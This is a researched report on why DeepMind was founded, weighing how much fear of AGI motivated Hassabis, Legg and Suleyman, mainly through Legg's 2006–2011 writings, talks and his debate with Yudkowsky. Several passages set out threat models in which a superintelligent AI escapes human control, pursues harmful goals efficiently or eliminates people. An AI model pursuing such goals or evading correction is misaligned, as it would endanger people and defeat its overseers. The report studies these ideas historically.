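# Why DeepMind was founded, and what part the risk from AGI played

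## The founders, the company and four explanations of its origin

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence company in London. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014. It merged with another Google laboratory in 2023 and became Google DeepMind. It became famous in 2016, when its program AlphaGo beat a world champion at the board game Go. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

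From the start, the founders meant to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do practically any cognitive task a human can. Writers on the company agree about that aim but disagree about the reason for it, and above all about how much the danger of AGI motivated the founders.

### The founders

Hassabis, born in 1976, grew up in north London with a Greek-Cypriot father and a Chinese-Singaporean mother. He learned chess at four and by thirteen ranked second in the world for his age. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019), a long report for the magazine *1843*, he went on to write the simulation game *Theme Park* at the games company Bullfrog, study computer science at Cambridge, and start his own games studio, Elixir, in 1998. Elixir's main project, an intricate political simulation called *Republic: The Revolution*, came out in a pared-down version to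 lukewarm reviews. Hassabis closed the studio in April 2005 and began a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London (UCL) the same year. His best-known result there was that people with amnesia also struggle to imagine new experiences, which suggests that memory and imagination are connected. Charles Matthews, who taught him Go at Cambridge, told Hodson that Hassabis at twenty already had a list of things to put in place before he could work on AI at the level he wanted. If Matthews remembers correctly, Hassabis had this ambition more than a decade before he met Legg.

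Legg, a New Zealander born in 1973, was working as a software engineer when he read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and concluded that human-level machine intelligence had an even chance of arriving by 2028. According to a 2023 TIME profile, he took this forecast seriously enough to go back to university. In 2003 he started a doctorate in Lugano, Switzerland, under Marcus Hutter, a theorist of idealised intelligent agents, and wrote a thesis titled *Machine Super Intelligence*. He had suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 2002, without knowing that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997. After Lugano he took a research post at UCL's Gatsby Unit, which studies the brain with mathematical models.

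Suleyman, born in 1984, had no scientific training. His father was a Syrian taxi driver in London and his mother a nurse. According to the biographer Sebastian Mallaby, speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, Suleyman's parents separated when he was in his mid-teens and both moved abroad, leaving him and a younger brother to look after themselves. He won a place at Oxford, but disliked it, left, and helped set up the Muslim Youth Helpline. He later worked on human-rights policy for the Mayor of London.

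### From Friars 2022 to Google

Legg and Hassabis met at UCL in 2009. The next summer, Hassabis presented his approach to AGI at the Singularity Summit, a conference in San Francisco, with the DeepMind logo on his opening slide. The project was therefore already under way before the company's legal founding, which some published accounts date to September 2010. Hodson says Hassabis officially founded the company on 15 November. Both dates match legal formalities listed in Companies House's *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)*. The company was incorporated as "Friars 2022 Limited" on 23 September and changed its name on 15 November. Its first director was a solicitor in Cambridge, so the founders probably took over a shell company that a law firm kept ready for clients.

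| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Hassabis and Legg meet at UCL |
| August 2010 | Hassabis speaks at the Singularity Summit |
| 23 September 2010 | Incorporation of Friars 2022 Limited |
| 15 November 2010 | The company takes the name DeepMind |
| 7 December 2010 | Hassabis becomes a director, Suleyman company secretary |
| 23 December 2011 | Legg and Suleyman become directors |
| 24 January 2014 | The founders leave the board as Google takes over |

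The later dates come from Companies House's list of officers, *People for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)*. For most of 2011, Hassabis was the only founder on the board. But a board seat only reflects formal control, and TIME describes Legg as chief scientist since the company's founding.

### AGI and the danger from it, as people saw them in 2010

Superintelligence is a machine far more capable than humans at almost every cognitive task. Many people who expect AGI expect superintelligence soon after it, because a machine that can do any intellectual work can also do AI research and help design a better version of itself. "The Singularity" is a name for the upheaval that would follow if repeated improvements of this kind came quickly.

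In this report, AGI risk means the danger that AGI or superintelligence causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Even without malice, a system may end up with a goal its designers did not intend, and if it also plans better than they do, they may be unable to correct it. Misuse, in which a criminal or government uses a powerful system to harm other people, is a separate concern.

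Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American theorist, called the hoped-for solution "Friendly AI", meaning AI designed to stay good for humans however capable it becomes, ideally with proof that it will. The Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was a non-profit that grew up around his work from 2000. It first aimed to bring about superintelligence, but within a few years it turned to making it safe. The institute also ran the Singularity Summit, which the investor Peter Thiel helped to fund. The summit's audience was mixed. Hodson lists talks from the 2010 programme on defeating ageing and on replacing the human body, so speaking there did not mean that someone was worried about extinction.

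Most AI researchers took no part in this. In a company post, *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*, Hassabis (2019) described AI in 2010 as "a very unfashionable area". Talk of *general* intelligence was even further from the mainstream. Legg told TIME that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who pioneered the neural networks behind present-day AI, both thought he was "pretty crazy" for his forecast. Mallaby places the Summit "on the borderline between visionary and weirdo".

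Because of this isolation, a scientist who announced in 2010 that he was building AGI risked his reputation, which is a reason to believe he meant it. Adding that AGI might kill everyone was riskier still, so a founder's public silence about the danger is weak evidence that he was unconcerned.

### Four explanations

According to the safety-first account, concern about AGI risk was a founding motive of DeepMind. Software Engineering Daily's *Demis Hassabis and the Race to Build AI with Sebastian Mallaby* (2026), the introduction to a podcast, briefly states this view, saying Hassabis believed that AGI was achievable and "that it should be built safely and deliberately". The account also requires the founders to have believed that others would build AGI anyway, and that the outcome depended on who built it first or how they built it. Supporters of the account usually leave out this premise,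 but without it, fear of AGI is on its face a reason not to build it. If the account is true, the founders should have expressed this whole chain of reasoning in what they wrote or told people at the time. The young company should also have spent money on safety when no customer or regulator was asking for it.

Mallaby is the leading proponent of the science-first account, which holds that the founders wanted to understand and build intelligence, and that risk was a secondary concern that belonged mainly to Legg. Ahmed (2026), in *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower*, reports that Mallaby said of Hassabis at a London event that "his primary motivation is scientific discovery". If this account is right, Hassabis's plans should predate his meeting Legg, his early talks should focus on the brain and on method, and expressions of worry about catastrophe should come mostly from Legg.

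According to the social-purpose account, the founders, especially Suleyman, wanted a powerful new tool for solving social problems. TIME describes the mission as developing AGI and then using it "to solve humanity's problems". If this account is right, early plans should name the problems, and Suleyman should have helped shape the mission as well as handle the administration. The timing of actual projects is a poor test. DeepMind's health division dates from February 2016, more than five years after the founding, but even founders who cared a great deal about applications would have put them off if they thought they had to solve intelligence first.

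The sceptical account, later framing, is that safety became central to the founding story only afterwards, when it served recruitment, control or reputation. UnHerd's *Demis Hassabis* (2026), a review of Mallaby's biography, is sceptical in a similar way and describes Hassabis as "fashioning a persona", although it targets his modesty rather than his talk of danger. If the later-framing account is right, references to AGI risk should be rare before about 2014 and should multiply when there was something to gain from them. A sceptic might point to DeepMind's response in 2019, when Hodson asked about a contract limiting Google's power over any AGI the company built. DeepMind declined to discuss the details and replied that ethics oversight had been "a priority for us from the earliest days". That claim was useful in the 2019 argument about who was in charge, but it may still be true.

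These accounts are more compatible than they seem. Three people founded the company, and Legg could have joined out of worry about AGI, Hassabis out of curiosity and Suleyman out of a wish to do good. The accounts conflict only if each is taken to give the single motive of the whole company. The later-framing account is also compatible with any of the others, since people can exaggerate a concern they really had. It contradicts the safety-first account only if the concern was absent or trivial in 2010.

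A founder may want AGI for the sake of science and also think that only a careful group should build it. He then founds a company out of curiosity, but his worry affects what kind of company it is. Mallaby describes Hassabis in much this way. In a passage quoted in *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd" but shared its assumption that a single leading project offered the best chance of safe AI. For each founder, it helps to ask whether he would have started DeepMind had he thought AGI harmless, and whether he would have run it differently. If both answers are yes, that fits the science-first account with safety as a constraint. Fear of AGI was indispensable to the founding only if the first answer is no.

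### How much each kind of evidence can bear

Most of what the public knows about the founding comes from people's recollections, many of them given since safety became a public virtue. For his biography *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby (2026) spent more than thirty hours with Hassabis. He also drew on accounts from Suleyman, by then estranged from Hassabis, and from rivals such as Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI. These other sources protect the book against one man's version, but less against hindsight, because the interviews began only around the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. By then, anyone who ran an AI laboratory had a reason to appear careful.

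Some small details are also doubtful. Hodson writes that Hassabis, while still at school, told his friend Suleyman that the world needed grand simulations to solve its toughest social problems. The story fits the social-purpose account, but Hassabis finished school in 1992, when Suleyman, going by the birth date in the register, was seven. Perhaps Suleyman was the one at school and the conversation came years later, or perhaps the story was embellished in retelling.

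Other recollections are corroborated only for a later period. Legg told TIME that he would often raise AGI and its risks with job applicants to see how they reacted. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, confirms that talking to him left her worried about her children's future, but she joined in April 2018, so her testimony cannot show what Legg said to the first recruits. Recollections that are unflattering to the speaker deserve more trust. Hindustan Times' *Sir Demis Hassabis* quotes one from Mallaby's book that someone trying to appear cautious would be unlikely to invent. It concerns the decision to approach Google: "I'll get a shitload of computers and then I'll solve intelligence."

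Investors' motives are indirect evidence of the founders' motives. They show which hopes or fears the founders' pitch had to address, and some investors may have backed the company because they feared AGI. But this does not prove that the founders shared that fear, because founders with an outlandish project and no product take money where they can find it, and few people with money took AGI seriously in 2010.

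Actions that required a sacrifice are stronger evidence of the founders' motives. Paying people to study the safety of a machine that does not exist yet uses money that could go toward building it, and a founder who cared only about appearances could have found a cheaper gesture. But some sacrifices have a second explanation. The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, the contract Hodson reported, would have appealed equally to founders who feared AGI and to those who simply did not want Google to run their laboratory.

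Papers written before the company existed avoid most of these faults. Of the three founders, only Legg left such papers. When he wrote them, he had no investors to reassure or recruits to attract, and he could not have known that concern about AGI would later reflect well on him. But the papers are evidence only of his own views, and he could have believed AGI was dangerous and still worked on it for some other reason.

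## What Legg wrote and said about AGI risk, 2006–2011

Legg was writing about the safety of superintelligence by 2006, four years before DeepMind was founded, and was still doing so in 2011. He set out his views in blog posts, his doctoral thesis, an online argument with Yudkowsky, a public talk and written answers to a questionnaire. Throughout, he agreed with the Singularity Institute that AGI could be catastrophic but disagreed about what to do.

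### From Webmind to Lugano

Before his doctorate, Legg worked at Webmind, a New York start-up where the researcher Ben Goertzel was trying to build a thinking machine. Webmind failed, but the two men stayed in touch. Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence" as a title for one of Goertzel's books.

Webmind may also be where Legg first came across Yudkowsky's ideas. Goertzel endorsed the Singularity Institute's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a near-book-length proposal by Yudkowsky, signing as Webmind's chief technology officer. Keach Hagey, a journalist and biographer of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, claims that Yudkowsky first inspired Legg to think about superintelligence.

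Legg's own statements only partly support her. When he spoke to TIME, he credited Kurzweil's book. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) attributes the idea of an "intelligence explosion" to the mathematician I. J. Good, who published it in 1965. He mentions Yudkowsky only on the last page of the main text, as the Singularity Institute's principal research fellow, and notes that none of Yudkowsky's writings had yet appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed journals. The acknowledgements thank some twenty people, but not Yudkowsky. This is weak evidence against her account, since a doctoral student had nothing to gain from telling his examiners that a self-taught outsider had influenced him.

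If Legg took up the subject at Webmind, he got it from Yudkowsky at a time when Yudkowsky was in a hurry to build superintelligence and thought he could make it friendly along the way. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, recalls that in 2001 he had already noticed the problem of Friendly AI but still meant to press ahead. He recalls deciding only in late 2002 that he must not write any code until he understood how to make it safe. Legg's later position was closer to Yudkowsky's earlier view than to the one Yudkowsky ended up with.

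Yudkowsky probably shaped the way Legg thought about the danger, and by 2008 the two knew each other well enough for Legg to address him as "Eli". Hagey's statement that Yudkowsky was "first" is doubtful, though, because Kurzweil has at least as good a claim. Yudkowsky later introduced the founders to Thiel, which shows that he was on good terms with them but not that they owed their ideas to him.

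### A measure of intelligence

Legg defended his thesis in Lugano on 17 June 2008. The thesis is about AIXI, his supervisor Hutter's mathematical model of a perfectly intelligent agent. AIXI considers every hypothesis about its surroundings that a computer program could express, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. It would need infinite computing power, so nobody can build it. Legg used it to study, in theory, what very intelligent machines would be like.

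Legg needed a definition of intelligence before he could call AIXI intelligent. He collected existing definitions and looked for what they had in common. The university's notice of his defence, *Machine Super Intelligence* (USI, 2008), describes the collection as the largest published. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes the definition that Legg and Hutter arrived at, which says that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

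Legg then turned this sentence into mathematics. Everything outside the agent counts as its environment. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is simply a number. A maze is an environment in this sense, and so is a chess opponent. To achieve a goal is to collect reward. Legg considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, including those with an element of chance, and scales the rewards so that no agent can collect more than 1 in total from any of them. The intelligence of an agent π is then

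Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An unweighted sum over infinitely many environments could grow without limit, but these weights keep the score between 0 and 1. Simple environments carry the most weight, so an agent that fails at them cannot make up for it by doing very well in a few complex ones.

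Suppose there are only two environments, each with a left lever and a right lever. In environment A, the left lever always gives a reward. In environment B, the rewarded lever alternates, starting with the left. Suppose also that the shortest program for A is 2 bits long and the shortest for B is 3 bits (real programs are far longer). A then has a weight of 2^(−2), or 1/4, and B has a weight of 2^(−3), or 1/8. An agent that always pulls left gets all the available reward in A and half in B. An agent that always alternates, starting with left, gets half in A and all in B. A third agent works out the pattern after a few mistakes and gets 0.9 of the available reward in both.

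| Agent | Reward in A (weight 1/4) | Reward in B (weight 1/8) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pulls left | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3125 |
| Always alternates | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Learns the pattern | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3375 |

The learner wins although it is never the best in either environment. This is the sense in which the measure rewards generality.

Suppose the left lever in A releases medicine into a town's water supply, and someone replaces the medicine with poison without changing the agent's observations or rewards. The learner still pulls left and still scores 0.3375, because rewards enter the formula only as numbers. The measure doesn't depend on whether a goal is good. An agent with a high score becomes very good at getting whatever its rewards favour, and AIXI, which has the highest possible score, would pursue a harmful goal as efficiently as a kind one.

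This separation later became known as the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Nick Bostrom put the thesis forward in 2012, and *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* restates it. Legg's definition does not prove this about real machines, since it leaves goals out of what it measures. But anyone who worked with the definition for years would have found it hard to believe the most common reason people give for not worrying, that a very intelligent machine must also be kind.

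A weakness of Legg's measure is that it ignores efficiency. Muehlhauser points out that if two agents are equally able to get what they want but one needs far more time and computing power, most people would call the other more intelligent. Legg's formula gives both the same score. Legg conceded that it was still a theoretical definition, which would need further work before anyone could use it as a practical test. He suggested that such a test might start agents on trivial problems of pattern recognition and interaction, add harder ones step by step, and keep checking that they can still do the easy ones.

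### The last chapter

Legg called his title "deliberately provocative" and wrote that superintelligence was "almost taboo" among researchers. In the final chapter, he argued that it was possible, surveyed ways people might build it, and asked whether building it was a good idea.

Legg's case that intelligent machines were possible rested largely on hardware. A human cortex has about 10^14 synapses, and neurons fire roughly a hundred times a second, which gives a crude estimate of 10^16 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of the day performed 10^15, and engineers were already designing machines ten times faster. Legg reckoned that if the estimate for the brain was a hundred times too low, the world would have to wait ten years for fast enough hardware. He claimed only that nobody could rule out intelligent machines, and that even a small probability of them made the subject important.

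Legg expected that once someone had convincingly demonstrated general intelligence in a machine, a larger and more powerful machine would soon follow, and then the runaway self-improvement that Good had called an intelligence explosion. He argued that humans dominate the earth because of their intelligence, not their size or strength, so they would lose the advantage their position depends on if machines surpassed them. The outcome might be unprecedented wealth or "some kind of a nightmare scenario".

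Legg argued that if researchers waited until intelligent machines seemed close, they would have no time left to think through the ethics. Ethical thinking usually lags behind technology, he wrote, and people had argued for centuries over principles as basic as racial and gender equality. "We need to be seriously working on these things now." He named the Singularity Institute as perhaps the premier organisation doing so and listed the speakers at its 2007 conference, among them Thiel, Kurzweil and Peter Norvig, the director of research at Google. He also hoped that his introduction to AIXI would encourage people to study the safety of intelligent machines mathematically, as a doctoral student associated with the Institute was already trying to do. The chapter closes with Lord Acton's remark that absolute power corrupts absolutely. Legg thought this too pessimistic about human nature, but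 added that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power.

These pages are good evidence that Legg took the danger seriously in 2008, but they are milder than some later retellings suggest. The section on danger is only about two pages long. It never mentions extinction or explains how a machine might end up harming anyone, and Legg does not answer the question in the section's title. He asks for preparation rather than restraint, and his last sentence raises the possibility of both avoiding disaster and reaching an age of unprecedented prosperity.

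Legg also won the $10,000 Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence Prize, a large sum for a young academic. He criticised the Institute's strategy both before and after the thesis, so the money did not make him a loyal supporter, although a cynic could see the praise and the prize as an exchange of favours.

### Whether anyone could prove an AI friendly

As Legg understood it, the Institute wanted a proof of friendliness before anyone built a powerful AI. In 2006 he asked on his blog whether such a proof was possible, and for a time he thought he could show that it was not. Nintil's *On the possible futility of friendly AI research*, a 2016 blog post, says that Legg had sketched an impossibility proof about ten years earlier and that it turned out not to be solid.

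In a comment under that post, a reader reconstructs the idea. A proof that a machine is both powerful and safe must include a proof that it is powerful. Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent system of mathematics rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, seems to make that impossible. The commenter saw a gap in this argument. One could try to prove that *if* a machine is very capable, then it is safe, without proving that it is capable.

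Legg proved a related result in his thesis, by a separate argument. He considered programs that learn to predict sequences, a basic part of intelligence, and showed that a program able to learn very complex sequences must itself be complex. According to USI's notice, it follows that "simple but extremely powerful artificial intelligence algorithms are impossible". He also showed that very powerful prediction programs exist, but that mathematicians cannot prove that any particular program is one of them. This result concerns power, not safety, so it does not rule out the Institute's programme. But it would have made Legg doubt that AGI would come from a neat theory whose properties someone had worked out beforehand.

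Legg's comments in 2008 show that he thought safety could not be proved and was all the more worried for that reason. This is not clear from the 2006 posts alone, which might suggest that he thought Friendly AI a waste of time and therefore saw little to fear.

### The argument with Yudkowsky

In the autumn of 2008 Legg criticised Yudkowsky's plan for AGI in the comments under Yudkowsky's post *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He summed up the plan as finding an extremely robust solution to Friendly AI and only then building a powerful AGI. He thought this was risky because anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete design for an AGI would probably miss something important. He also thought the solution would take longer to find than the first powerful AGI would take to build, so somebody else would build one first.

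Yudkowsky replied that the two problems were one. He described Friendly AI research as AGI research that ruled out the many designs that would prove unstable, so an engineer could not add safety later. The point about rivals did not change his mind. He wrote that the problem was no easier because time was short, and that "You're not being graded on a curve." In his post he had described people who worry more about a competitor beating them than about killing everyone by their own mistake, and had admitted that he used to argue as they did. Another commenter, Vladimir, pressed Legg with a similar argument, that there is no point in getting somewhere faster unless the plan leads somewhere good.

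Legg maintained that the Institute was one small group among many, attempting a harder version of the problem and allowing itself fewer methods. If it was not going to build AGI first, its work was unlikely to affect the future of humanity. Most of the AI researchers he talked to thought that concern about safety was "nuts", even those who expected superintelligent machines within a few decades. He therefore preferred "a machine that will only probably kill us" to one whose makers had never considered safety. He summed up his position as "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI", because that AGI was likely to be the one that mattered.

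Much of this disagreement depends on the chance that a careful group builds AGI first and the chance that its AGI is then safe. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a group that insists on proof, as Yudkowsky wanted, has a 1% chance of being first and a 90% chance of then being safe, which gives a 0.9% chance of both. A group that takes Legg's approach, building as safely as it can without proof, might have a 20% chance of being first and a 10% chance of then being safe. That gives 2%, so Legg's approach is better. But if an AGI without a proof has only a 1% chance of being safe, the 2% falls to 0.2% and Yudkowsky's approach is better. The choice therefore depends on how deadly an AGI would be if its makers had tried hard to make it safe but could not prove they had succeeded. Yudkowsky thought almost any mistake would be fatal, while Legg thought effort short of proof could improve the odds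 a good deal.

Goertzel, Legg's former employer, shared his doubts about method but was less worried. In *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, he accepted that advanced AGI might threaten human existence but rejected the stronger claim that an AGI without a provably friendly design would probably end in catastrophe. He complained that he had to construct the argument for that claim himself because he could find no clear statement of it. Legg talked about AGI killing everyone almost as readily as Yudkowsky did, but like Goertzel he expected to learn how AGI works by trying to build it.

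In this exchange, two years before DeepMind existed, Legg wrote down all the beliefs that the safety-first account of its founding requires, from the danger of AGI to the importance of who builds it first. Expressing these views there did not make him popular, and he had not yet written that he should therefore build AGI himself.

### "Funding safe AGI"

In August 2009, Legg published a blog post titled "Funding safe AGI". He wrote that, from the outside, the Institute seemed to regard AGI as so dangerous that only a single, centrally coordinated project aiming at a provably correct system could be safe. Legg thought that relying on one heavily constrained project made failure almost certain.

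He proposed a parent organisation that would work like a venture capital firm for AGI. It would back several promising teams, drop those that made no progress and take on new ones with new ideas. It would also develop general ideas about safety in the background. When a team began to make serious progress, the organisation would then focus on making that team's design as safe as possible.

The plan answers both objections he had made to Yudkowsky. Several teams have a better chance than one of being first, and safety researchers would eventually have a real design to study. But someone has to recognise when progress becomes serious. The team about to succeed would be best placed to do so, and it would also have the strongest reasons not to slow down. The plan also works only if there is enough time between the first clear signs of AGI and the arrival of a system humans can't control.

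DeepMind differed from the organisation in the post because it was one company with one leadership, which in Legg's terms made it closer to a horse than to the owner of a stable. Legg described the same order of work in the post and in his later statements: build first, think about safety in the background, and concentrate on it when success comes near. The post also shows that in the year he met Hassabis, Legg was already thinking about how a privately funded organisation might pursue AGI, with safety as part of its purpose.

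### The Halloween scenario

On 31 October 2009 Legg gave a talk, also called "Machine Super Intelligence", to about fifty people at Birkbeck College in London. His hosts were UKH+, a group of transhumanists, who hope to improve human beings through technology. Wood (2009) described the talk on his blog two days later, in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*.

The last of the 43 slides presented a vision of the early 2020s that Legg called the Halloween Scenario. It began with three assumptions. Desktop computers capable of a petaflop (10^15 operations per second) would be widely available. AI researchers would have powerful algorithms to explain and replicate deep belief networks, an early type of neural network with many layers. Neuroscientists would have a fairly good understanding of how the brain learns from reward.

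Legg concluded that many research groups would be working on brain-like AGI designs, and that some would show promising results and so gain access to the supercomputers of the day. Those machines would by then run at an exaflop, a thousand times faster than desktop machines. The problem, Legg added, was that there would be no practical theory of Friendly AI by the early 2020s. Wood explained that an algorithm almost at human level on a petaflop machine might suddenly become superintelligent on an exaflop machine, with completely unpredictable results.

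Legg spent most of the talk supporting the assumptions. He described MC-AIXI, a scaled-down version of AIXI that could already learn noughts and crosses, rock-paper-scissors, small mazes and a simple form of *Pac-Man* without prior knowledge of how to play them well. He reported that researchers were using genetically modified mice to switch parts of the brain's reward system on and off and find out what each part does. When he asked people in that field whether they would have a good understanding of the system before 2020, they typically said yes, well before then. The figures also agree with his thesis. An exaflop is 10^18 operations per second, a hundred times his estimate for the brain, so even his pessimistic case for hardware fell within the scenario.

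Wood's report is second-hand, and he admitted that it might be unfair to dwell on the ending of such a wide-ranging talk. By his account, Legg spent about a hundred minutes on the first thirty or so slides, which dealt with algorithms. That part of the talk would have sounded enthusiastic about AGI. But Legg chose to end with the danger, which he placed only a little over ten years away.

The scenario also raises a problem for the plan he had published in August. If near-human algorithms can become superhuman as soon as someone moves them to a larger computer, a parent organisation may have very little time to shift its attention to safety. Wood considered two responses. One was to draw researchers away from other kinds of AGI and into Friendly AI, which he thought very hard because so many groups worked independently. The other was to find reasons to think that AGI would take longer, which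 he thought reckless. He did not mention that a worried researcher might instead try to lead the field himself.

### The 2011 answers

In 2011 a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's writings, emailed AI researchers questions about risk and published their replies. DeepMind had existed for some months by then, but the introduction to Legg's answers described him only as a computer scientist who had worked on AIXI with Hutter. He therefore had little chance to advertise the company, though he would have known that his readers took AGI risk seriously.

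The first question was when human-level machine intelligence would arrive, assuming no global catastrophe halted progress. Legg gave a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He was optimistic even compared with other enthusiasts. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* summarises the views of 21 attendees at a 2009 AGI conference. Their median dates for a machine passing the Turing test, which means passing for a human in conversation, were 2020, 2040 and 2075 at the same three probabilities. The milestones are not identical, but Legg's 50% date was twelve years earlier than theirs. On the last day of 2011 he wrote on his blog that his forecast was unchanged and that he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a system that had mostly taught itself basic vision, hearing, movement and language.

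His best-known answer concerns extinction. He thought that humans would probably die out eventually and that technology would probably play a part. He put the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he did not think anybody had a good estimate. The question had asked about the results of "badly done AI", so it is unclear whether he meant the danger from AGI in general or only from AGI built carelessly. With so wide a range, he was mainly saying that he did not know, but even 5% is a very high risk to assign to something he was trying to build. He thought prolonged human suffering quite unlikely, because he expected that a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do it efficiently.

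Legg expected the people who understood the first human-level AGI to scale it up well beyond human ability, after which the machine would probably begin to improve itself. Self-improvement might go very fast, or it might prove impossible because each gain in intelligence required far more computing power than the last. This view makes his build-first plan easier to defend than the Halloween talk did, because a careful team can refuse to take the decisive step if that step is up to them.

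He also repeated his old objection to the Institute. Asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before they attempted AGI, he called it "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". Researchers could not agree on what intelligence was or how to measure it, let alone how a human-level AI would work, and he said it was hard to make something safe without knowing what it was. He thought they could usefully study some theoretical questions in advance, but that any abstract analysis would be shaky without a concrete understanding of AGI. A reader on LessWrong objected that researchers could understand AGI without building it. They could study the possible designs, establish which were safe, and only then build one of those. This is a serious objection because Legg had just founded a company to build AGI, and his original answer does not address it.

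Legg ranked AI as his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second, though he said he knew little about pathogens. He thought the problem needed much more money, but that money might also make things worse. He saw the main obstacle as cultural, because few researchers expected human-level AGI in their lifetimes, and until they did, serious study of its risks would remain on the fringe.

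Legg wrote that awareness of the danger was too low, but that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might start to panic in secret and set off an arms race. He therefore did not simply want to raise the alarm. Someone who believes this has a reason to work on AGI quietly and to say little in public about how powerful or dangerous it could be. Along with the fear of ridicule, this belief could explain any silence about risk in DeepMind's early publicity. It was also convenient, because a company trying to get ahead of everyone else could regard its own discretion as a precaution.

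The last question was what milestone would lead Legg to expect human-level AI within five years. He found it difficult to answer, but suggested a machine that could learn to play a really wide range of games from raw perceptual input, and transfer what it had understood from one game to another. This is a practical version of the measure in his thesis, with a collection of games in place of the set of all environments. It is also close to a description of DeepMind's own research, so the company was trying to bring about what Legg would have taken as a sign that AGI was near. That research first became widely known through a program that learned Atari games from the pixels on the screen.

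### From Legg's worry to the company's motive

Legg had described AGI risk in his thesis, argued about it with the people who knew most about it, and ended a public lecture on it, all before Friars 2022 Limited existed. This rules out, at least for him, the strongest form of the later-framing account, in which he discovered the risk only when recruits, regulators or journalists began to care about it.

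It is harder to say whether the worry made him want to found a company. His reasoning in 2008 and 2009 favours having a careful group at the front of the field, and a group can only get there with money, computers and talented people. But the same reasoning would suit anyone who wanted to build AGI for its own sake and needed a justification. Legg had wanted to work on AGI since he read Kurzweil, and he would probably have tried to build it even if he had thought it harmless. His fear more likely affected how he thought people should go about it. He thought safety research should be under way in the background, and that the most careful effort should be saved until a design began to work.

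Legg's writings also cannot show what Hassabis and Suleyman believed. Both could easily have learned his views, since his thesis was public and, according to Wood, the Halloween slides were on his website, with links to videos of the talk, in the year Legg and Hassabis met. Hassabis therefore almost certainly knew that his business partner thought AGI might kill everyone, but that doesn't mean he agreed. Hassabis had planned since his student days to work on AI, and Legg was one of the few scientists with a mathematical theory of general intelligence and a proposal for measuring it, which was reason enough to want him as a partner.

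## Hassabis's 2010 talk and the mission to "solve intelligence"

Unlike Legg, Hassabis left no writings about AGI from before the company existed. The earliest evidence of his views on it comes from August 2010, when he gave an interview to a technology website and then spoke at the Singularity Summit. Both times he explained how he would build AGI but, as far as the surviving accounts show, did not discuss its dangers.

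### A route between rules and wiring

Hodson gives the fullest account of the talk, which he lists as "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI". Hassabis told the audience that researchers had tried two approaches to AGI and that both were mistaken.

One approach was symbolic AI, in which people write down the rules a machine needs in order to think. A symbolic program for diagnosing illness, for example, relies on experts to supply every rule linking symptoms to diseases. The approach was popular in the 1980s and 1990s but never led to general intelligence. Hassabis thought the workings of the mind were too subtle to describe this way. He also complained that traditional AI had spent decades ignoring the only known example of high-level intelligence, the human brain, according to the blog htmwatch (2010), whose author watched a recording that December.

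Other researchers were trying to copy the brain's wiring into computers, in projects such as Blue Brain in Switzerland and SyNAPSE in the United States. Hassabis compared the size of this task to mapping every star in the universe. He also thought these researchers were looking at the wrong level, like someone trying to learn how Microsoft Excel works by studying a computer's transistors. In The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010), the interview published two days before the talk, he said that AGI by this method was "at least 50 years away".

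Hassabis proposed an approach between the two. He wanted to find out which algorithms, or procedures, the brain uses to solve problems, and then write software that uses the same ones. The software would not have to carry them out as the brain does, since silicon has different limits from living cells. Brain scanners that show activity while a person performs a task had begun to make this research possible.

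Hassabis was most interested in how the brain gets from perception to concepts. He told The Kurzweil Library that no good machine-learning algorithm could go from raw perception to an abstract idea, such as what a city is or how heavy something is. He and his colleagues at UCL were studying how the brain does it, and he planned to build what they found into an AGI. But htmwatch questioned whether this required a separate mechanism, arguing that everything people know ultimately comes from their senses, so a system with enough layers might form abstract concepts from sensory data without one.

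Hassabis's example of a procedure worth borrowing was memory replay. He told the Summit that recent studies showed the brain replays experiences during sleep and draws general principles from them. An animal might find food behind a blue door on Monday and behind a different blue door on Tuesday. If its brain replays both days at night, it can pick out what they had in common and discard the rest. A program can similarly store its experiences and learn from each one many times. Hodson points out that this closely resembles reinforcement learning, the method of learning from trial and reward that DeepMind came to concentrate on, so the talk fairly described what the company went on to do.

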